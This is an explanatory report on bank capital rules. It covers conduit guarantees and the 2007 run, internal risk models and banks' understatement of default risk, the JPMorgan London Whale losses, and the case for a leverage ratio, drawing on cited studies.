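Canadian banks followed the wording of their capital rule closely. In 2004 Canada's regulator introduced a capital requirement for ordinary liquidity guarantees but exempted those that paid out only in a general market disruption. Most Canadian conduits switched to the exempt version. Moody's and Standard & Poor's thought it too weak to protect investors and stopped rating Canadian conduit paper, but a local agency kept rating it. When investors stopped buying the paper in 2007, some banks refused to pay because the disruption was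 not "general", and money market funds were among the investors that took large losses. The Canadian guarantees had moved risk away from the banks, which American guarantees almost never did.

### The run of August 2007

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate. By December, investors had cut their total holdings of conduit paper from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

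Conduits with liquidity guarantees held up about as well as those with credit guarantees. Where the guarantee was weaker, the amount of paper fell to about half of what it would have been had it kept pace with them. Investors evidently considered the two strong guarantees equivalent, even though one required a tenth of the capital of the other. They were right, as Acharya and colleagues found when they traced what happened to the paper by the end of 2008:

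| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $844 billion | none |
| Credit | $204 billion | none |
| Extendible | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |
| **All** | **$1,396 billion** | **2.5%** |

If anything, the last column is too high, because it includes as defaults all closed conduits for which no confirmation of full repayment was found.

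The size of the sponsors' losses is far less certain. Hardly any bank published its losses on conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. On those assumptions, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The one bank they cite as a check, State Street, lost roughly 23% before tax. They describe the sponsor losses as bank losses, but the figures cover every type of sponsor. Commercial banks' conduits account for about three quarters of the total, and banks had also sold guarantees to some of the other conduits.

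Share prices also suggest that the losses came back to banks. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a bank with no conduits. Over all of August, they returned 2.3 points less. There was no such gap in the previous seven months.

Sachsen needed a government rescue on August 17. It had sponsored $12.5 billion of conduit paper with only $1.3 billion of core capital, and an 8% capital requirement would have required $1 billion against those assets. The 30 largest sponsors together would have needed another $69 billion, about 6% more capital than they had. Most big banks could have managed an increase of that size, so Acharya and colleagues think a full requirement would have helped more by discouraging conduits than by absorbing their losses.

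### What the design shows about motive

A guarantee that paid out like a credit guarantee but counted as a weaker commitment is hard to explain except as a way to save capital, and people in the market discussed this openly. Moody's told readers in 2003 that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without "holding incremental regulatory capital". *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, a set of slides by Kisin and Manela (2015), quotes State Street's chief investment officer as saying that the firm bought conduit paper only if it was "100 percent sure" that a bank fully supported the paper.

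The design can't show that bankers knew how dangerous the assets were. A banker who trusted the AAA ratings would have wanted the same guarantee as one who was gambling. In an earlier version of *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) concede that all their evidence on conduit performance comes from after the fact. Poor risk management, weak governance or short-term thinking may have led managers to ignore the risk. Conduits also had attractions besides saving capital. German states had guaranteed the debts of regional banks like Sachsen, and many of these banks borrowed heavily before the guarantees ended in 2005 and apparently put the money into conduits.

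### The price of avoiding a capital requirement

Kisin and Manela used the conduit loophole to estimate what capital requirements cost banks. A bank should move assets into conduits until the last dollar moved costs as much as the capital relief is worth to it. The value that the bank places on relief is therefore

extra cost of conduit funding ÷ improvement in the capital ratio

with both measured per dollar moved. Take a bank with $1,000 of risk-weighted assets and $90 of capital, a ratio of 9%. It moves $10 of business loans into a conduit. Under the 2004 rule $1 of the guarantee still counts, so risk-weighted assets fall by $9 and the ratio rises by about 0.08 percentage points. If conduit funding costs 0.025% a year more than the bank's other short-term borrowing, after tax, the move costs a quarter of a cent. At that rate a full percentage point costs about 3 cents a year. To gain the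 point honestly, the bank would need $10 more capital, which at the 8 cents per dollar used earlier in this report costs 80 cents.

They applied this method to 18 American banks that sponsored conduits between 2002 and 2007. A one-point increase in required core capital would have cost these banks a combined $220 million or so a year. In a summary of the work, Manela (2016) puts the cost to an average bank at $14 million, or 0.4% of its profits. An upper bound that uses a deliberately inflated cost of equity is about ten times higher.

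The low figure is closer to the cost of getting around the capital requirement than to the cost of capital itself. Manela points out that if equity is expensive, a low figure means the rule isn't working, and estimates that regulators would have had to raise requirements by ten points to raise banks' true capital by one. One reason to doubt the low figure is that sponsors kept only about 1–3% of their assets in conduits, which is surprisingly little if capital relief was so cheap. They may not have needed more relief, or conduits may have had costs that don't show up in interest rates.

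### Redrawing the boundary

American accountants changed the consolidation test in 2009. A company must now consolidate an entity if it directs the entity's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Selling a note that covers the first 0.1% of losses no longer affects the result. The banking regulators then abolished their exemption in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2010). They also gave themselves the power to treat an entity as consolidated for capital purposes even when the accounting rules don't require it. Most commenters wanted at least three years to adjust. The regulators allowed an optional delay of six months and another six months of partial relief, but neither applied to the leverage ratio.

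The Basel Committee had to change how it counted the guarantees, because changing the accounting alone would not have been enough. Many European banks had started consolidating their conduits in the early 2000s under international accounting standards, but most of their regulators still treated the assets as off the balance sheet. Basel II had counted short-term liquidity guarantees at 20%, and at zero if they could be used only in a general market disruption. In 2009 the Committee raised both to 50%, and its later securitization framework generally counts them in full.

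### Lending to the lenders

Banks now often finance risky companies indirectly, by lending to private credit funds. These funds raise money from investors, borrow more from banks, and lend to mid-sized companies, many of them owned by private equity firms. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024, revised February 2026) shows why banks like this arrangement. The fund puts its loans into a separate entity, and the bank lends that entity perhaps $65 for every $100 of loans. Because so much collateral backs the bank's loan, it can qualify as a securitization with a 20% risk weight.

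| $65 of bank lending | Typical spread | Capital required | Spread as a share of required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to mid-sized companies | 6.5% | $5.20 | about 81% |
| To a private credit fund's entity | 2.65% | $1.04 | about 166% |

These spreads are before losses and running costs. Per dollar of capital, the safer loan earns the bank twice as much.

This arrangement resembles the conduit business, but it does lower the bank's risk. The fund's own money absorbs the first $35 of losses, whereas Ormond Quay's equity was only 0.3% of its assets. Chernenko and colleagues examined business development companies, a type of private credit fund that must publish its holdings. The median company had a capital ratio of 36% under bank rules. In a version of the Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates losses in a severe recession, the companies' assets lost 16.6% on average, less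 than half of the $35 cushion. So the funds are not simply doing what banks do with less capital. Chernenko and colleagues think that taxes and the cost of close supervision also help explain why the loans have left banks' balance sheets.

These companies make up only about a fifth of private credit, and the law limits their borrowing. Federal Reserve figures for 2025 show well over $1 trillion of bank loans to nonbank financial firms, but that category also includes mortgage companies and many others, and part of its recent growth came from banks reclassifying existing loans. The total is therefore of little use for estimating how much loss others would absorb before the banks lost money.

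PYMNTS's *Private Credit Sector Could Benefit From New Bank Capital Rules* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that new US capital rules could help private credit, even though they are meant to encourage banks to lend more directly. Banks would have less reason to lend through a fund if the risk weight on loans to companies fell, but more reason if the weight on loans to funds fell.

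## Internal models: letting banks measure their own risk

Banks used securitization and conduits to get around risk weights that treated every business loan alike. Basel II reduced the incentive to do this by letting large banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. But this meant that each bank supplied some of the numbers used to set its own capital requirement.

### Why regulators relied on the banks

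A supervisor can't examine every borrower, but a bank that has lent to a company for years has seen its accounts, knows its managers and has a record of any late payments. Large banks were already turning such information into internal ratings, which they used to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Regulators hoped that basing capital requirements on the same information would stop the rules from penalizing safe loans and would reward banks for measuring risk well.

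Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe how this worked in Germany, where the rules took effect in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 applied to use internal models, but they accounted for about half of the loans. The others stayed on the standard approach, under which nearly all unsecured business loans kept their 100% risk weight. To get a model approved, a bank had to show supervisors that it had relied on the model in its own business for at least three years. After approval, it had to check the model's estimates against actual defaults every year. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

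The new approach had two versions. In the "foundation" version, a bank estimated only the PD and the regulator fixed the other inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimated those inputs too.

### The formula

| Input | Meaning | Usual foundation value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | Chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year | Bank's own estimate |
| Loss given default (LGD) | Share of the debt the bank loses if the borrower defaults | 45% if unsecured |
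| Exposure at default (EAD) | Amount the borrower will owe at that point | Set by rule |
| Maturity (M) | Remaining life of the loan | 2.5 years |

The PD describes the borrower, not the loan, so two banks that lend to the same company should report roughly the same PD. The LGD can differ because one bank may have better collateral or better lawyers.

The formula starts from a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and works out how many borrowers would default in it. It rests on a simple picture in which a company's fortunes depend partly on the economy and partly on its own luck, with both following a bell curve:

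bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × 3.09) / √(1 − R)]

N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and G works in reverse, so G(1%) is −2.33. A company with a PD of 1% therefore defaults if its fortunes fall below −2.33. The 3.09 represents the very bad economy. R measures how closely companies' fortunes move together, and the regulator sets it at 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), which is somewhere between 12% and 24%. Then:

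capital per dollar lent = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

risk weight = 12.5 × capital per dollar lent

The formula subtracts the PD because banks should cover an average year's losses out of interest income and reserves. The maturity adjustment is (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². This adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, since the borrower's condition has more time to get worse. The bank multiplies the result by the EAD to get a dollar amount.

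Suppose a bank reports a PD of 1% for a company that owes it $100, and then finds a reason to report 0.5% instead:

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-year default rate | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting the PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Multiplied by an LGD of 45% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | $7.39 | $5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The two risk weights match the Basel Committee's illustrative table for Basel II. The example leaves out Basel II's 6% increase to the total. Halving the probability of default cuts the requirement by about a quarter, or $1.82.

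Under the formula, a loan to a very sound company with a PD of 0.05% needs $1.57 of capital, and one to a struggling restaurant chain with a PD of 5% needs $11.99. The 1988 rule required $8 for both. The requirement rises most steeply with PD among safe borrowers, so a cut in the PD from 2.5% to 2% saves only 58 cents, less than a third of what the same half-point cut saves in the example.

### Error, optimism and gaming

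A bank's estimates of the probability of default (PDs) may turn out too low because of honest error, optimism or gaming. Honest errors should include both high and low estimates and be unrelated to how much capital the bank has. An optimistic bank's estimates are mostly too low, but the bank believes them, so it charges low interest and lends freely. If a bank is gaming the rule, its PDs should be lowest where it has most to gain, and its other decisions may show that it expects more defaults than it reports.

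Competition makes deliberate underestimates of risk harder to tell from honest errors. Suppose three banks are bidding to lend $100 to a company whose true probability of default (PD) is 1%. Their models estimate 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, so on average they are right. The first bank needs $1.82 less capital than the second, which saves it about 15 cents a year if each dollar of capital costs an extra 8 cents. It also expects to lose about 22 cents less a year to default. It can therefore offer the lowest interest rate and will probably win the business. If this happens repeatedly, each bank ends up with the borrowers whose risk its own model underestimates, an effect economists call the winner's curse. The estimated PDs of the loans actually made will then be too low, even though nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate.

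### The same firm under two sets of rules

German supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime a bank had some loans whose PDs affected its capital requirement and others, still awaiting approval, whose PDs it reported with no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at the 45 banks, using Bundesbank records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012:

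| | Loans under internal models | Loans awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the model rules | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported lower risk for the riskier group. In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that the reported probabilities of default were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low.

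The recession explains part of this. For loans under internal models, the PDs were too low by 1.5 points in 2008 but by only 0.3 points in 2010, when the economy was recovering. But the other loans went through the same recession, and their PDs were about right in 2008 and 0.9 points too high in 2010. Between 2008 and 2012, the difference between the two groups never fell below one point.

The groups might still have contained different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's model was already approved for that portfolio and the other's was not. Both banks were estimating the same firm's probability of default (PD) within a year. PDs that counted toward capital were 22–29% lower than PDs that didn't. The median PD was 0.38%, and correcting it for a gap of this size would raise the capital required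 for €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

General optimism can't easily explain the gap, because it remained after adjusting for differences between banks in each year. Supervisors also don't appear to have approved the worst models first. Banks started with the portfolios on which they had the most data, and the approved models were better at telling which borrowers were more likely to default, though their estimates of default risk were too low overall.

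The understatement was also larger at banks with more to gain from it. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower PDs, and so did banks that relied more on lending for their income. Larger banks reported somewhat higher PDs, but this is weak evidence either way because Behn and colleagues had no firm expectation about size.

They also sorted all the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated the requirement using actual defaults:

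| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, using reported PDs | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required. Most of the shortfall was in the group with the lowest PDs, where understating a PD reduces required capital the most.

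The steep pattern in the table is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. If a bank makes random errors and its loans are sorted by reported PD, borrowers whose risk it underestimated will collect in the lowest group. But random errors should also fill the highest group with borrowers whose risk the bank overestimated, and the banks understated risk there too. When Behn and colleagues compared PDs for the same firm instead, the understatement was only about 7% larger for fairly safe firms than for fairly risky ones.

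The higher interest rates are the main sign that banks knew they were understating risk. They also suggest that the winner's curse isn't the whole explanation, because a bank that wins business by underestimating risk should charge less than its rivals. But the credit register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from firms' accounts, and could do so for about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 observations. In a 2015 draft, they also acknowledged that a bank with a strong position in part of the market might charge more for reasons other than risk.

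The bias came in with new lending. When an existing loan moved to an approved model, its PD hardly changed. But among loans under internal models, PDs understated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the rules took effect than for those made in the year before. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavorable information that does not appear in a company's accounts, such as doubts about its management. Such omissions are hard to detect and may not feel like cheating. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud, and the final version of the study (2022) describes the banks as having "optimized" the regulation.

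Loans under the advanced approach, which lets banks choose more of the inputs, had lower risk weights than loans under the foundation approach, but larger losses and higher interest rates. This suggests that banks understated risk more when they controlled more inputs. However, this only compares averages, and the PDs don't follow the pattern. In the last three of the five years, they were further below actual defaults under the foundation approach. Perhaps banks that could choose a low LGD had less need for a low PD.

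Banks with internal models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks after 2007 and favored firms with low PDs. Regulators had intended the formula to steer banks toward safe borrowers, but these were also the borrowers whose risk the banks understated most.

### Banks that share a loan

Large American companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that each fund part of one loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used supervisory records of the PDs that 15 banks reported for such loans between 2010 and 2013. The records cover 14,870 loans with a PD from at least one bank. Where two or more banks had reported on the same loan, Plosser and Santos could compare their PDs at the same date.

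Banks with lower capital ratios reported lower probabilities of default. The probabilities reported by a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third.

Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low PDs remained after they adjusted for each bank's lasting characteristics, so that the comparison rested on changes in a bank's capital over time. They made this adjustment because some banks may simply be less cautious than others, which would explain both their low capital and their low PDs. The link was also stronger for private companies, whose finances outsiders find harder to check, and for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio. Differences in caution between banks do not easily explain either pattern.

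They also looked at the banks that arranged the loans and had the most say over the interest rate. Among these, the PDs reported by banks with little capital explained less of the variation in interest rates than those reported by well-capitalized banks. This would happen if weak banks used one estimate of a borrower's risk to price the loan and reported another to the regulator, but it would also happen if weak banks just had poor models.

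The American and German results conflict on one point. Plosser and Santos found the link with capital strongest for risky borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe ones. The shape of the formula is used to explain both results. A bank gets more relief for each point it takes off a safe borrower's PD, which would explain the German result. The American result would follow because a bank has to take more points off a risky borrower's PD to get the same relief. Cutting a PD from 2.5% to 2% lowers the risk weight by about 7 percentage points, as does cutting one from 1% to 0.8%. The two findings may be compatible, since the German study measured proportional differences. But if arbitrage predicts both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it.

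Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, reached a milder conclusion from a similar comparison, using estimates that nine large American banks gave in May 2011 for 659 shared loans. The median PD was 0.36%, and half of the time two banks' PDs for the same loan differed by more than 0.17 percentage points. But only three banks differed clearly from the median bank in a consistent direction, two reporting lower PDs and one higher. Most of the disagreement looked like ordinary error, though the PDs varied so much from loan to loan that the study could have missed a moderate bias at the other banks.

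The larger gaps were in LGD. One bank's estimates averaged 13 percentage points below the median bank's, and another's averaged 17 points above. The median LGD was about 41%, so these two banks expected to lose roughly 28% and 58% of what a defaulting borrower owed. The formula makes capital proportional to LGD, so the second bank would need about twice as much capital as the first for the same loans.

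Firestone and Rezende think that much of this may be legitimate, because the rules allow banks to differ in how they manage and measure risk. They found that banks with a higher LGD for a loan tended to take a smaller share of it, as they would if they believed the estimate. Capital requirements are an unlikely explanation, because these estimates did not yet determine any bank's capital requirement. The nine banks were still in or approaching a trial period, during which the 1988 rules applied. The study is therefore also a poor test for gaming, since the banks had little to gain from it yet. At least some of the banks in Plosser and Santos's sample were in a trial period too, which makes the link they found with capital more surprising.

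In 2013 the Basel Committee made its own comparison of large banks and attributed up to three quarters of the variation in their average credit risk weights to real differences in what they held. A bank that mostly makes well-secured mortgages should have a lower average than one that lends to small businesses, so a low average alone doesn't prove that a bank is understating its risk. The Committee attributed the rest of the variation to the practices of banks and supervisors. For a few banks, these practices could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction.

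Comparisons between banks, however, can't reveal an error that all the banks share. If every bank reported half the true PD, their estimates would agree and the comparison would show no problem. The German study is more informative about such errors because it checks the PDs against what borrowers later did.

### Forecasts of trading losses

Banks' internal models for traded assets usually estimate value-at-risk (VaR), a daily loss that the bank should rarely exceed. If a bank reports a 99% VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If it does so on ten days, the reported figure was probably too low.

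In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that losses exceeded a bank's reported VaR substantially more often in the quarter after its equity capital fell. Turbulent markets might explain both, since they reduce capital and produce losses larger than models based on calmer times predict. But the researchers found further support for the idea that banks underreported risk to save capital at a threshold in the Basel penalty rules, where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Banks seem to have underreported their trading risk even though daily results make it easier to check than PDs.

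### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades so large that other traders called the unknown person behind them the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from emails, recorded calls and interviews, although the main traders in London refused to speak to investigators.

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, which work like insurance against company defaults. At the end of 2011 the office had bought more of this protection than it had sold. It had recently made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt, but the portfolio lost value whenever the economy looked healthier.

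In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The simplest way was to close positions. The traders estimated that closing 35% of the portfolio would cost $516 million and reduce risk-weighted assets by $10 billion. At the 8% minimum, that would have freed $800 million of capital, so the bank would have spent about 65 cents for each dollar freed. The head of the office, Ina Drew, asked whether the traders could avoid a "fire sale". She also wanted to keep the chance of another gain like the one on American Airlines.

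The traders then considered changing the measurement. The bank's official model put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion. By January the office had its own estimate of $20.9 billion. If the bank had accepted that figure, the portfolio would have needed about $1.6 billion less capital, even if the traders sold nothing. On January 19 the traders sent Drew a table of four scenarios, which differed in the model used and in how quickly the traders would reduce the positions. Their "target" scenario combined the office's own model with gradual selling and had the smallest expected loss.

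They also began selling protection on other groups of companies. In principle this would offset the protection they had bought, and the premiums made up for some of the losses. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The offset did not work even by the bank's own measure, since in late January each additional billion dollars of one major position increased VaR by about $1 million. The portfolio's risk-weighted assets also rose.

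The bank had set internal limits on VaR, and in January the office exceeded its limit. Dimon and other executives approved temporary increases. On January 30 the bank approved a new VaR model that the office had developed, and the office's VaR dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The bank did not follow a recommendation to lower the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million at the same time. By April 6 the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million, about twice the limit, under the old one.

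JPMorgan denied to the Subcommittee that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk. The office's analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated the risk. But the office was pressing for a replacement while it was over its limit, and the bank skipped the usual months of running both models side by side. It probably would not have hurried to adopt a model that doubled its risk estimate. In May the bank found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas, and it went back to the old one.

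Another measure, the bank's Comprehensive Risk Measure, indicated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but staff in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was an estimate of a bad outcome, not a forecast, so its closeness to the eventual loss is partly luck, but it was the right order of magnitude. The office's reported VaR at the time was well under $100 million, though VaR covers a single day and would have been much smaller in any case. Meanwhile, the office's lead analyst was pressing colleagues for a way to sort the trades into categories that would produce the "optimal" risk-weighted assets, meaning the lowest.

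Some of what the traders did was closer to fraud. As losses grew, they valued their positions at prices that made the losses look smaller, and the bank later had to report another $660 million of losses for the first quarter. But managers could see much of the rest, and they received regular notices as the office broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times in four months. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received notice of the new VaR model and asked no questions about it.

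The executives had ordered a lower number, and the direct way to get it was expensive. The traders looked for a cheaper way, which led them to a model that produced lower figures and then to a much larger portfolio. Dimon told the Subcommittee that he had expected the office to make the reduction "wisely", but had not specified how.

### Why supervisors struggle to catch it

The German supervisors had approved the models that produced the low PDs, and could have made banks fix them. Behn and colleagues suggest several reasons why the supervisors didn't. They had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, whereas the researchers could pool them all. They also did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Finally, the bias came from new loans, which had no earlier PD to compare against.

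Small biases are also hard to prove. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.38% for each of 1,000 borrowers when the true PD is 0.49%. The supervisor should expect 3.8 defaults a year at the reported PD and 4.9 at the true one, but chance alone moves the number by about two either way. It would take roughly ten years of data to be reasonably confident that the PDs were too low, and by then the bank may have changed its model. It would take even longer if defaults cluster, as they do in recessions.

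Banks risked little if their models were wrong. Plosser and Santos point out that American rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly, and they suggest that regulators need a way to make honest estimates worthwhile for banks.

Regulators have mostly responded by checking banks' models more closely and restricting what banks can do with them. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The final part of Basel III raises the minimum default probabilities that banks may use, specifies in more detail how they must estimate their models' inputs, and adds the output floor.

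Regulators could go further and write the models themselves. Behn and colleagues expect this would reduce the bias but doubt it would solve the problem, because banks would still change their behavior once they knew the rules. A bank that can't alter the regulator's model can still work out which borrowers are riskier than the model estimates, and lend to them.

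## The leverage ratio: a limit that ignores risk

A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without adjusting for risk, so it avoids disputes over risk estimates. A bank gains nothing by understating a probability of default (PD) or seeking a generous risk weight, because the calculation uses neither. But a leverage ratio also discourages banks from holding safe assets. When the Basel Committee added one in 2010, it kept the risk weights as well.

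### When it binds

The Basel III minimum is 3%. Total exposures include loans, securities and a converted amount for promises such as credit lines. A bank under both rules needs whichever amount is larger:

required capital = max(8% × risk-weighted assets, 3% × total exposures)

The two amounts are equal when risk-weighted assets are 3/8 of total exposures, an average risk weight of 37.5%. Below that, the leverage ratio binds. The small bank at the start of this report has an average risk weight of 60%. It needs $4.80 of capital under the risk weights and $3 under the leverage ratio, so the leverage ratio makes no difference to it.

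The 37.5% threshold is a simplification, because the leverage ratio counts only Tier 1 capital (shareholders' equity and a few close substitutes), while the 8% rule also counts other kinds of capital. Basel III's Tier 1 requirement, including the standard buffer, is 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, which would put the threshold at about 35%.

A bank with more government bonds is in a different position from the small bank. Here it swaps some of them for business loans:

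| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (0% weight) | $60.00 | $52.50 |
| Home mortgages (50%) | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Business loans (100%) | $20.00 | $27.50 |
| Risk-weighted assets | $30.00 | $37.50 |
| Capital required by the 8% rule | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| Capital required by the leverage ratio | $3.00 | $3.00 |

The bank has added $7.50 of business loans and still needs $3 of capital. If the loans earn two percentage points more than the bonds after expected losses, the swap adds 15 cents a year to profit, or five percentage points to the return on capital. The risk weights now bind, so every further dollar swapped requires another 8 cents of capital.

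The same rule makes very safe business unattractive. While the leverage ratio binds, another $100 of government bonds requires $3 of capital. Using the earlier figure of an extra 8 cents per dollar of capital, this costs the bank 24 cents a year. If the bonds earn only 10 cents more than the bank's borrowing cost, the bank is better off without them.

### Blum's argument about honesty

The obvious reason for a leverage ratio is that it provides capital against risks that the risk weights miss. Blum (2008) argued in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* that it can also make banks report their risks truthfully.

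Blum considers a rule under which required capital depends on the risk the bank reports. The bank knows its own risk, but the supervisor doesn't and seldom catches an understatement. When the supervisor does catch one, it can take no more than the capital the bank has left, which is nothing if the bank has already failed.

Suppose a bank with $100 of risky loans should hold $8 of capital, but could pass itself off as a safe bank and hold $2. Each dollar of capital it avoids saves it 8 cents a year. It has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case the fine takes all its capital. These numbers are invented, but they show how a leverage ratio changes the bank's decision:

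| Leverage ratio | Capital if the bank lies | Saving from the lie | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | 48 cents | 20 cents |
| 3% | $3 | 40 cents | 30 cents |
| 4% | $4 | 32 cents | 40 cents |

Without a leverage ratio, the bank does better by lying than by telling the truth. A 3% ratio reduces that advantage, and at about 3.6% telling the truth becomes the better choice. The ratio reduces what the bank can save by lying and ensures that the bank has something to lose.

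Part of the saving comes from limited liability. If the loans lose $10, shareholders who put in $2 lose only that, and creditors or the deposit insurer bear the other $8. Blum compares this to a put option, the right to hand an asset to someone else at a fixed price. The option is worth less to shareholders who have more of their own money in the bank.

A risky bank that reports its risk truthfully holds $8, so the leverage ratio doesn't bind it. The ratio binds only the safe bank, which needed $2 and must now hold $4. Someone who looked only at which banks the ratio binds could conclude that it burdens safe banks for no purpose, even while it was deterring risky banks from claiming to be safe.

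The premise that a bank knows its risk is partly right. German banks charged high interest rates on loans with low reported PDs, which suggests that they knew something they weren't reporting. But many banks trusted the AAA ratings on mortgage securities, and no incentive can make a bank report a risk it doesn't know about. In Kiema and Jokivuolle's model, where some loans receive the wrong rating, a leverage ratio led formerly low-risk banks to take more risk. It could still make banks safer, because they had more capital when misrated loans went bad. If banks don't know their risk, Blum's point about honesty doesn't apply, and the case for a leverage ratio depends on the capital it provides.

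The premise about supervisors holds up well for small biases in estimated probabilities of default, which can take a decade to prove. But under a leverage ratio, supervisors also have to check that a bank has counted all its exposures, and they had trouble doing so when banks moved assets into conduits. Counting exposures is still easier than checking thousands of estimated probabilities.

A supervisor can't fine a failed bank, but it can ban the managers from the industry or recover their bonuses. The larger problem is that there may be no penalty even when the bank could pay one, as Plosser and Santos noted of the American rules on internal models. If the expected fine in the table were zero, lying would be profitable at every leverage ratio below 8%. Blum's mechanism works only if the supervisor is willing to punish, which a leverage ratio doesn't ensure.

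### Which ratio predicted trouble

The financial crisis made it possible to compare the two ratios. Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank said that the two largest Swiss banks were among the world's best-capitalized large international banks by risk-based measures and among the worst by simple leverage, SWI swissinfo.ch reported. One of them, UBS, needed a government rescue in October 2008.

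*Bank Capital* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2010) tested whether banks with more capital had better stock returns in each quarter from early 2006 to early 2009. It covered 381 listed banks in 12 countries and adjusted for differences such as size, liquidity and reliance on deposits. Before the crisis, capital made little difference. During the crisis, large banks with higher leverage ratios had better returns, while the standard Basel ratio had no significant link with returns. The researchers concluded that investors did not believe the risk weights, especially for large banks.

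When Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues counted only common equity as capital, the risk-weighted ratio also became significant, though the leverage ratio still had a larger effect. The Basel ratio therefore performed poorly partly because of what regulators allowed banks to count as capital. Stock returns are also an indirect measure of distress, since a government rescue that saves a bank's creditors can either ruin its shareholders or help them.

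*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) takes its title from the way a dog catches a frisbee, by following a simple rule instead of solving equations. Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-based capital ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

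Banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in that crisis. A cutoff of about 4% would have best balanced missing banks that failed against flagging banks that survived. Both figures come from one crisis and 37 failures, so they aren't enough to determine a future minimum.

The best predictor that Haldane and Madouros tried was the market value of a bank's equity divided by its unweighted assets, which explained about ten times as much as the Basel ratio. They present this as a victory for simplicity. The calculation is simple, but the measure doesn't ignore risk, because a share price reflects investors' opinions about how risky the bank's assets are.

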